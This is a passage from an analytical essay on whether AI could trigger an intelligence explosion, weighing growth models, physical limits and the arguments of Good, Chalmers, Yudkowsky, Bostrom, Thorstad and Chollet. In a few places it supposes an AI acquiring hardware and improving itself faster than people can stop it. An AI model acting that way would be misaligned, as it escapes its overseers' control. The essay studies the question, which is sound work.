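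The reply is that this describes only pretraining. When a model is post-trained on problems whose answers a program can check, it learns from the attempts that succeed, not from human answers. Finding a proof can be far harder than checking one, so a simple checker can train a model to do things that neither the checker nor its programmers could do.

Go is the purest case because its rules alone determine who has won. DeepMind trained one version of its self-taught program on 4.9 million games against itself (Carlsmith 2020, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*). A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would need about 27 lifetimes to play that many.

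This kind of training does need some successes to start from. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of producing at least one success to reinforce in a thousand attempts, but at a rate of one in a billion, that chance falls to one in a million. Training on human text helps by getting the model to sometimes succeed, and developers can then move on to harder problems as it improves.

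The objection still largely holds where nobody can check the answer quickly. Ord thinks performance may plateau in such subjects, even with unlimited computing power. Chan and colleagues expect advances in biology, for example, to depend more on slow, noisy or expensive experiments. AI research falls somewhere in between. A program can measure whether a new training recipe reduces a model's errors, but it can't measure today whether a research direction will produce useful results in two years. Still, AI research is much closer to mathematics than most human work is, so Aaronson's hope that the upheaval will stay within "hard math problems" seems rather optimistic.

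Machines are passing the human level at different times in different subjects. Genewein and colleagues expect that the first system to match an ordinary person on most intellectual tasks will already be superhuman at many of them. They think a plateau near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems working together.

### Where the upper limits are

Ord distinguishes six kinds of ceiling that AI could run into. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn many facts, would lose a sufficiently unfair game and could not predict chaotic systems such as the weather far ahead. Mathematics also sets limits, two of which were proved in the autumn. No machine will get the exponent of matrix multiplication below 9/4, and unless P = NP, none will find a fast algorithm that gets past the barrier in the Unique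 Games Conjecture.

Physical resources set a lower ceiling. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the energy for one arithmetic operation on a current chip at about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is about 50 million times the minimum, although a single operation erases many bits. Fetching one bit from memory takes over 30 times as much energy as the operation, so chips, like brains, use most of their energy to move information.

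Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts about how many arithmetic operations a second it would take to match the brain. He compared estimates based on the signals between neurons, on computer models of small parts such as the retina, and on Landauer's limit applied to the brain's 20 watts. He thinks 10¹⁵ a second is more likely than not enough, finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. Nvidia's H100 AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so by Carlsmith's middle estimate one chip matches a brain in raw computation, though it uses about 700 watts. To perform as well as a brain, it would also need enough memory and the right software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create.

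Ord's next ceiling is the type of hardware. Ho and colleagues estimate that today's kind of chip could become about 200 times more efficient than it was in 2023. The H100's work would then take 3.5 watts, well under the brain's 20. But if the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, matching it would take 350 watts, and the brain would still be more efficient. A completely different design could go further. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that the only way around Landauer's limit is reversible computing, which erases nothing, so one can always work back from the output to the input. This requires a great deal of extra memory or time.

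Machines aren't limited to the brain's 20 watts. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, estimates that the best ordinary chips could perform about 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year with 1% of the Earth's energy budget. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, that equals nearly 800,000 brains for every person alive. The model's low estimate, which assumes less efficient chips and only as much energy as people use today, gives about 300 brains each.

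More computation doesn't automatically produce more intelligence. AIXI is a theoretical perfect general agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes and picks the actions with the best expected results. No computer can run it, but programs can approximate it, and they improve with more computation. Genewein and colleagues warn, however, that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computation to improve steadily.

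The remaining limits could be much closer, and there is no formula for locating them. Neural networks, even when perfected, might be a poor way to turn computation into intelligence. Human learning is some evidence that better methods exist, because a lifetime of steady reading comes to about 2 billion words, while language models train on trillions of word fragments. The comparison isn't quite fair, since people also inherit a brain that evolution has shaped for a very long time. Training data might lack things that people know but never write down. Or the first systems that try to improve themselves might not be good enough to get far. Ord concludes that an intelligence explosion could stop well short of perfection, and that two explosions needn't end at the same level.

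### Other ways past the biological limit

Embryo selection could also lead to greater intelligence, without machines that exceed human ability. Parents who use IVF could choose the embryo with the best genetic score for intelligence. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the possible gains in 2014, assuming that the relevant genetic differences between embryos of the same couple have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. Choosing the best of 2 embryos would add about 4 points on average, the best of 10 about 11.5, the best of 100 about 19 and the best of 1,000 about 24. These figures are maximums because they assume a perfect genetic test. If the test's score correlated at only 0.3 with the true genetic value, choosing the best of 10 would add about 3.5 points.

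Shulman and Bostrom also considered growing eggs and sperm from the chosen embryo's stem cells and repeating the selection in the laboratory. Five rounds of picking one embryo in ten might add up to 65 IQ points, making the resulting people cleverer than almost anyone who has ever lived. Nobody has done this with human embryos, and the children would still take years to grow up.

Brain-computer interfaces already let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech. They would help healthy people much less, because the brain itself limits people to about 10 bits per second, however fast its connection to a computer. The interfaces also require surgery, and medical trials take years.

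Whole brain emulation would go furthest. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices, scan them, trace every connection and run the result as a program. A successful emulation would think like a person but have the advantages of software, such as being easy to copy, so it could start an intelligence explosion of its own. In 2024 researchers finished a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map doesn't fully show how each connection behaves. Storage is also a problem. Carlsmith describes one large brain simulation that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to record the strength of every connection, so its creator had the computer regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step instead.

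Bostrom's *Superintelligence* ruled out human brain emulation for about the next fifteen years, and argued that partial success might teach researchers enough about the brain to build AI first. Most authors expect AI to come first anyway, because its developers don't need to understand the brain, have far more money and can test an idea in days. A company that trains a new model every six months will have trained about fifty by the early 2050s, when an embryo that parents choose today might finish a doctorate.

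## Does history show that capability can rise suddenly?

Machines may be able to far exceed human intelligence and still take centuries to do it. People who expect it to happen quickly often appeal to history. The world economy now grows thousands of times faster than it did in the Stone Age, a few changes to an ape's brain produced a species that went to the Moon, and some inventions far outperformed their predecessors as soon as they appeared. Those inventions were jumps in level, but an intelligence explosion would be a change in the rate of growth. The economic record shows that kind of change, so it is the most directly relevant.

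### More people, more ideas

Inventing something takes the same effort however many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions. For most of history, better technology also meant more food, which let the population grow. Kremer (1993) turned this feedback loop into a short mathematical model in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

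Suppose that output *Y* depends on technology *A* and population *p*, with a fixed amount of land:

$$Y = A\,p^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α is below 1 because each extra farmer on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is therefore $A\,p^{\alpha-1}$. Kremer assumes, as Thomas Malthus did, that population rises or falls until income per person settles at some fixed level $\bar{y}$. Solving for *p* gives

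$$p = \left(\frac{A}{\bar{y}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Kremer also assumes that each person adds the same amount *g* to the growth rate of technology, which then grows at the rate *gp*. Putting the two assumptions together,

$$\frac{\dot{p}}{p} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

where $\dot{p}$ is the yearly change in population. The growth rate is proportional to the population itself.

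Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, so each doubling takes as long as the last. In Kremer's model, every doubling of the population also doubles its growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. Suppose there are 100 million people in year 0, and the first doubling takes 1,000 years. The last column below gives Kremer's historical estimate for the nearest year in his table.

| Year | Population in the example (millions) | Years until it doubles | Historical estimate (millions) |
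|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 170 |
| 1000 | 200 | 500 | 265 |
| 1500 | 400 | 250 | 425 |
| 1750 | 800 | 125 | 720 |
| 1875 | 1,600 | 63 | 1,325 |
| 1938 | 3,200 | 31 | 2,213 |
| 1969 | 6,400 | 16 | 3,693 |

The doubling times add up to 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … = 2,000 years, so the population passes every finite number before the year 2000. This is hyperbolic growth, which looks almost flat for most of its course and almost vertical at the end. It interests people who expect an intelligence explosion because it can become sudden without any new cause.

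Nobody expects the infinity to happen. Ord compares it to the singularities in physical models, which physicists treat as a sign that something the model leaves out must become important before that point. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and announced, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. World population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion.

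Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. Annual population growth rose from about 0.0003% at the start to 2% in the 1960s, and was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. A straight line through zero fits the data well, as the model predicts.

Kremer also used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. The larger regions had more people and so should have developed faster. By 1500, the regions' order of technological development matched their order of size. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then Australia. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that if size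 made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120.

Five regions aren't many, and they differed in other ways, such as which animals and crops people could domesticate. With its parameters set to match the Old World, the model also predicted only 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, against an estimate of 0.36. The comparison still gives some reason to think that more people produce more technology, without relying on the shape of the world growth curve.

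### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the last. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted three such periods to estimates of world output over two million years, and added the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
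|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

Each growth mode is about 140 to 250 times faster than the one before. If the next speedup were similar, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

Hanson explains the transitions by supposing that a new kind of economy begins as a small part of the old one. Suppose 1% of an economy doubles every year and the rest grows by 3% a year. In about seven years the fast part makes up half of the total, and overall growth has risen from 4% to more than 50%, even though neither part's growth rate has changed. Hanson adds that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as the size of the rest of the economy limits them. By his account, only a handful in history have raised the whole economy's growth to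 their own rate.

The figure in weeks deserves little confidence. World output has never doubled in 6.3 years, though when Hanson revised the paper in 2000, he thought the economy was halfway through a slow transition to that faster rate. The doubling time was then about 15 years, but output took 19 years to double. His other version of the model, which fits the data almost as well, gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. The predicted dates are no more reliable. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996.

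### Roodman's date of 2047

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, went back to a single accelerating curve but treated it more carefully. His model includes random shocks, so that a plague or a run of bad harvests can delay everything that follows. Without the shocks and a small term for depreciation, it says that

$$\text{growth rate} = s\,y^{B}$$

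where *y* is world output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, it follows Kremer's rule. Any value above 0 leads to infinity in a finite time. Using estimates from 10,000 BC onwards, Roodman finds that *B* is about 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. His median date for infinite output is 2047, with a standard error of eight years.

The model puts the chance that output never explodes at about 1 in 10⁶⁹, but that figure assumes the model is right. Other choices of data move the median date of the explosion to 2041 or 2060, and fitting the model to population alone moves it to 2175. When Roodman fitted the model to output per person, the typical simulated history exploded before 6600 BC.

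Growth has also been slower than Roodman's model predicts since 1960. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If each later doubling took 68% as long as the one before, output would become infinite around 2060, over a decade later than Roodman's date. His date is earlier because his model overestimates how fast an economy of today's size grows.

Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He doesn't believe in infinite output, which would break the laws of physics. The instability could lead to explosive growth or to collapse. In one simulation he let economic activity use up natural resources, and output shot upwards as before, then fell to zero.

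### Why the acceleration stopped

Kremer's full model offers an explanation for the slowdown. At low incomes, people have more surviving children as they get richer, but at high incomes they have fewer, because their time is worth more and they spend more on each child's education. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, incomes rise, birth rates fall and population growth slows, which demographers call the demographic transition. Roodman reports that women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s.

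More ideas still produce more output, but the feedback loop has broken at the next step, because more output no longer leads to more people. Anyone who extends the old curve to 2047 has to explain what will replace that step.

A company with more revenue can buy more chips and run more copies of an AI model, without waiting the twenty years a person takes to grow up. If the copies can come up with ideas as well as people can, output will again increase the number of minds at work. This argument doesn't depend on estimates of ancient populations, but the growth record adds evidence that a similar feedback loop has operated before.

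### How good are the ancient numbers?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who spent months on the data, found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend in economic growth. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020), he traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks the evidence fits a single change in growth, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, at least as well as it fits a trend running through all of history.

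Kremer took most of his estimates up to 1900 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) shows how much of the atlas is guesswork. The atlas gives figures for Burma from 400 BC, but the only numerical evidence it mentions is a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses that began in 1871. It also has England's population growing by 750,000 between 1600 and 1650 and by another 750,000 in the next fifty years. McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for AD 1 partly by saying that it fitted the kind of curve everyone expected.

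That last habit may not have helped Kremer, because the curve they had in mind was exponential, and he had pointed out that smoothing the data that way would make it harder to find the acceleration his model predicts. The bigger problem is that small errors can change the answer. In Kremer's table, population grows 42-fold between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and then 2.5-fold by 1500. At the later rate, it would have grown 450-fold in the first period, so growth appears to have sped up a good deal. But if the population in AD 1 was really 255 million, one and a half times the estimate, then it grew 64-fold in the first period and would have grown only 30-fold at the later rate, so the acceleration disappears.

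Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had warned about errors of this size in his reply to Garfinkel. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but thought that discarding them removed only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. The reliable data begin around 1500 and clearly show growth speeding up. He also objected that a model that divides history into several periods has more adjustable numbers than a single curve, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong.

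Garfinkel answered, in the discussion below his post, that farming and industrial societies differ in so many ways that a one-off change is easy to believe. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals. Most of their people were poor and uneducated, and hardly anyone did organised research. In one account of the transition, a trade boom raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the machines then spread. Christiano replied that when so many causes matter, growth should change gradually unless something makes them all change together. Garfinkel thinks these changes may well have triggered one another, though he admits that no historian's account of this is fully satisfying.

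Holden Karnofsky, who has used accelerating growth in a wider argument about the importance of this century, wrote in *A note on historical economic growth* that the past data are a reasonable but ambiguous fit, which seems about right. Garfinkel's doubts weaken the smooth curve, and any date based on it, more than they weaken the precedent, because growth sped up greatly during the Industrial Revolution on either view. As Roodman pointed out in the same discussion, someone who believes in separate jumps can still expect another one.

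### From ape to human

The human brain is a second precedent. It is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's and has broadly the same parts. The difference in what the two species can do is far greater, so great that chimpanzees' survival now depends largely on humans.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses this history to argue against the view that intelligence gets exponentially harder to improve. If it did, each step in human evolution should have taken much longer than the last. But evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", but his longer analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion.

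He adds that people have never been able to use their gains to improve their own brains. Farming, science and computers all made humanity richer, but they didn't make anyone's neurons faster. An AI system could use its gains to get more hardware and better algorithms for itself, so he expects its growth curve to be much steeper than the human one.

In the best-known reply, the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argues that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing in a forest, where the ability to do science is of no use. So there may have been simple changes that would have made a chimpanzee's brain far better at science but were never selected for. When conditions changed and these abilities became useful, the easy improvements came quickly. Humans are also better than chimpanzees at the things chimpanzees evolved to do, but by a much smaller margin than at science.

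AI developers want useful systems from the beginning and test for usefulness constantly. If a simple change made a model much better at research, somebody would probably find it before many such changes built up. On this view, AI should improve in many steps, perhaps very fast ones, rather than in a single leap like the one from ape to human.

I find Christiano's reply convincing as far as it goes.

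The argument is weaker where developers get an ability they didn't aim for. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and skills such as arithmetic and programming first appeared as by-products. Once developers noticed that models could write code, they began to train for it directly, and progress sped up. Christiano accepts that this can happen within a single training run but doubts that it could happen to the whole field at once, because so many people are looking for useful abilities.

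The timing also counts against Yudkowsky's argument. Human brains reached modern size about 300,000 years ago, and nearly all of humans' power over chimpanzees came long afterwards, as knowledge built up. If the decisive change was becoming able to learn well from other people, it can happen only once. Language models already start from a large part of what humanity has written, so they can't make that leap again. They might make a different one, for instance by sharing what they learn far more completely than people can, but the human case is not evidence of how large that leap would be.

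### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil makes a broader claim about technology. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argued that people use each generation of tools to build the next, so the rate of progress itself grows exponentially, doubling about every ten years. With the rate in 2000 as the unit, the whole twentieth century then contains

$$\int_0^{100} 2^{-t/10}\,dt \approx 14 \text{ years}$$

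of progress, and the twenty-first contains nearly 15,000. Kurzweil's own round figure was 20,000. His curve never reaches infinity at a definite date, so it isn't hyperbolic, but anyone living through it would hardly notice the difference.

His best evidence is the price of computing. The amount of calculation a dollar buys rose through five kinds of hardware, from electromechanical machines to integrated circuits, with each kind replacing the last when it reached its limits. By his figures, that amount doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by the end.

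Critics object that "progress" as a whole has no unit of measurement. Kurzweil also plotted lists of great events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, which get closer together towards the present. People remember recent events better and divide them more finely, so a list made in any century would tend to show the same pattern. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that science has a "complexity brake", meaning that the more researchers learn about something like the brain, the harder it becomes to make further progress.

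Even the computing curve stopped accelerating. Epoch AI found in 2022 that the performance of graphics chips per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006. That is still very fast, but slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported for 2000. Many other technologies with good historical data also improve by a fairly steady percentage each year. Kurzweil was right that exponential trends can outlast any one kind of machine, but he gave much less reason to think they routinely speed up.

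### Technologies that jumped ahead of trend

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in nearly forty technological trends and published the results in 2020. The researchers measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. They found ten clear cases of jumps equal to more than a century of progress.

Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic example of a sudden rise in capability. The best conventional explosives of 1945 were less than twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and released as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT, or about 3,400 times as much as its own weight in TNT. Communication across the Atlantic also sped up suddenly in 1858, when the first transatlantic telegraph cable cut the time for a short message from more than a week to less than a day, although the cable failed after about three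 weeks.

Several of the others are weaker precedents. The *Great Eastern* was far larger than any earlier ship, mainly because investors were willing to pay for it, and it lost its owners a great deal of money. A company could produce a similar jump in AI by spending ten times as much on one training run, but to repeat the jump it would have to increase its spending tenfold again.

About a third of the trends contained at least one of these large jumps, and the average was roughly one per trend in a thousand years. That rate is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends after people suggested them as likely examples of large jumps. Large jumps are therefore possible but rare, and a forecaster needs a specific reason to expect one. The physicists who built the atomic bomb had one because they knew about the chain reaction years before the test.

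A jump in capability also doesn't make later progress faster. Nuclear weapons changed war and diplomacy, but they didn't help anyone invent the next weapon more quickly. The Industrial Revolution, by contrast, transformed the world by raising the rate of growth, though no single year would have looked like an explosion. Its steam engines improved over many decades, and Kremer puts the growth of income per person at 0.5% a year at the start of the nineteenth century and 2% at the end.

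### A rough base rate

Christiano suggests assuming that growth has a significant chance of speeding up each time the economy doubles, because past accelerations came after a certain amount of growth rather than a certain number of years. By Hanson's count, world output has doubled about 27 times since the hunting era began, and growth has shifted to a faster mode twice, first with farming and then with industry. This gives a crude estimate of a 7% chance of a shift per doubling, or roughly 30% over a century at the current pace of one doubling every twenty years or so.

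Two events are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could easily be three times higher or lower. The estimate also leaves out everything we know about the present, including the fall in birth rates and the arrival of machines that do research. But people who expect growth in the next century to be like growth in the last implicitly assume a rate of zero, and the estimate is well above that. It doesn't show when a change would come or whether AI would cause it. Christiano's reading of the record is "maybe, maybe not", and he concludes that we should look at what is happening in technology now.

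## If AI can design better AI, does an explosion follow?

The economic record makes another speedup possible, but Good thought he could establish more than that by reasoning alone. His argument comes to this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
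4. The first one is itself a human design, so it can design a machine better than itself, and that machine can do the same.
5. So there will be an intelligence explosion, and machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

Good didn't spell out the fourth step. The philosopher David Chalmers added it in *The Singularity* (2010), when he turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument. Given Good's definition, the first four steps hold up fairly well. The fifth doesn't follow from them, because "better" can mean very slightly better. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, its successor gains another 5%, the next one 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, for ever, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first machine's designers.

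In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers repeats a parody of Good's argument that he heard from a teacher in Berkeley. In the parody, a "superteacher" is one who surpasses every existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. Nobody expects one, since a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the pupils' brains have limits. Anyone who accepts Good's argument has to explain how designing AI differs from training teachers.

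### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers's version has three premises: there will be human-level AI before long; if there is, AI that surpasses the most intelligent human will follow soon after; and if that happens, superintelligence will follow soon after. He defines superintelligence as a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone could accept all three premises without expecting years of progress to fit into months.

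He supports the second premise by arguing that developers will probably reach human-level AI by a method they can extend. Sexual reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Developers can extend machine learning by improving the learning algorithm or training for longer.

The third premise is the one that matters here. Let *G*(*x*) be the intelligence of a system *x*, and let *G*′(*x*) be the intelligence of the best system that *x* can create. The proportionality thesis is that whenever *a* is more intelligent than *b*,

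$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}$$

Suppose people can create a system δ times as intelligent as themselves, and each system can create another at least δ times as intelligent as itself. After *n* generations, the total gain is at least δ<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 10% gain each time, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. The assumption has to hold only long enough to reach superintelligence. But exponential growth needn't be explosive. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, points out that a savings account at 1% interest also grows exponentially, without making anyone unimaginably rich. If each generation of AI took 20 years to design the next, the 49 generations would take nearly a thousand years.

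Chalmers has little evidence for the thesis. He observes that Alan Turing had a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person, yet it was enough for him to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers. Thorstad is right that one example can't support a claim about 49 generations.

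Chalmers knew this was the weak point. In his 2012 paper, which answered 26 commentaries, he was mildly disappointed that nobody had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thought his argument might largely depend on it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott did object in his commentary that a series of ever-smaller gains approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument defines each new system as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. That is correct, but it leaves open whether anyone can build such a system every time. His better answer is that much of the advance might come from machines being faster and more numerous. A machine that did as much in one second as the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond people even if its individual ideas were no cleverer than theirs.

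Chalmers also sorted the ways an explosion could fail to happen. There may be no self-amplifying ability, because humans are already near the upper limit of intelligence, because they can't build anything smarter than themselves, or because each improvement brings a smaller gain than the last. Or an ability may explode but have little connection with anything people care about. For example, programming skill might soar while the ability to make peace stays the same.

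His last group is what he calls defeaters, which stop people or machines from using an ability they have. They include disasters, resource shortages, reluctance to build a successor, and active prevention. He considered the last two the most likely. When he raised government prevention at the West Point military academy, however, the cadets and staff agreed that the United States wouldn't try it, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first.

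### From yes or no to how much

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked how much more capable a system becomes when it uses its abilities to improve itself. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and introduced it with the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The number *k* is how many neutrons each neutron leads to in the next round. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows without outside help. Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out in stages until *k* reached 1.0006, and the reaction then doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If the fast neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the reaction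 would have doubled every tenth of a second. The gain per round therefore determines whether the reaction grows, and the length of a round largely determines whether anyone has time to stop it.

Yudkowsky sketched three cases for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1, perhaps because each further gain in ability takes exponentially more computing power, so the AI's efforts to improve itself soon yield almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1 and AI speeds up the world economy gradually. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories. He thought the explosion most likely, mainly because of his reading of human evolution. But he admitted that nobody could calculate *k* for an AI, because people understand thinking far less than Fermi understood uranium.

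Bostrom's scheme in *Superintelligence* expresses a similar idea. In his own terms, it is

$$\text{rate of change of intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. In a simple model, an AI does all the design work and its optimisation power equals its intelligence, *I*. If *I* and recalcitrance both start at 1, intelligence initially grows by one unit a year. The outcome then depends on how recalcitrance changes each time intelligence doubles.

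| Recalcitrance at each doubling of intelligence | First doubling (years) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Stays the same | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Doubles | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Quadruples | 1.5 | 6 | 24 | 96 |

In the bottom row, recalcitrance rises faster than power. The ratio is then *I*/*I*², or 1/*I*, which gives $I=\sqrt{1+2t}$ after *t* years. The AI keeps improving itself forever, and each version is a better designer than the one before, but it takes 127.5 years to become 16 times as intelligent.

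In Bostrom's own example of an explosion, recalcitrance falls as in the top row. Intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. He chose this row because computing capacity had been doubling about every 18 months with, he supposed, roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort wasn't constant, and that computers haven't become twice as intelligent each time their capacity doubled.

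### Thorstad's case against

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. But he doubts that their growth could then keep accelerating until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence.

He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The fish near the surface are easy to catch, and after that each catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced over 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who does the research.

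Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) give the best reply in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They accept all of this and include diminishing returns to ideas in their economic model. Growth still becomes explosive in the model if two feedback loops outweigh those diminishing returns. One is technological, between fields of research, and the other is economic, with higher output paying for more research. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Thorstad acknowledges that some of his opponents' models already include diminishing returns, so his fishing argument can't settle the matter without numbers.

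His next argument concerns bottlenecks. If 90% of a process becomes infinitely fast and the other 10% doesn't change, the whole process becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.9} = 10$$

times as fast and no faster. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model provided that automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Yudkowsky had made a related point about his uranium bricks, which can't push the rod back out. An intelligent system would look for ways around whatever was slowing it down. That is true, although it might not find any. It is also worth noticing how large a tenfold speedup is. It would fit ten years of AI progress into one, which many people would call an intelligence explosion even if it never got any faster.

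Thorstad has something much larger in mind, and his critics have used this against him. Tom Davidson and a co-author distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis from a strong one in a paper they introduce in *rebooting the singularity*. They argue that the weak form is nearly as worrying for safety, has better arguments for it and escapes much of the criticism. They also defend the strong form, but by separating the two they concede something to Thorstad, because many of the most dramatic forecasts depend on sustained acceleration.

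His other main argument is about physical limits. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, has become harder to sustain because transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat, and new factories cost billions of dollars. This is good evidence against an explosion that requires ever-better hardware, but much weaker evidence against a software intelligence explosion, which would run on existing chips. Thorstad suggests that algorithms may also be close to their best possible performance, since people have worked on them for a very long time, but he doesn't estimate how close.

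### Chollet and the octopus

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argues in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that intelligence comes from a brain together with a body, an environment and a culture. He rejects the assumption, shared by Good, Chalmers and Bostrom, that it belongs to a brain on its own. He concludes that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck" (quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*). Chollet points to children who grew up without human company and could no longer learn to speak, and he doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for long.

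He also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. In his view, every intelligence is specialised, so there is no general quantity that could explode.

Yudkowsky answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem averages over every conceivable world, and in most of those the past is no guide to the future. The real world has patterns, and some methods find many more of them than others do. Take the problem of predicting a coin that may be biased. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance works well for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession says that after *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability that the next flip is heads is

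$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

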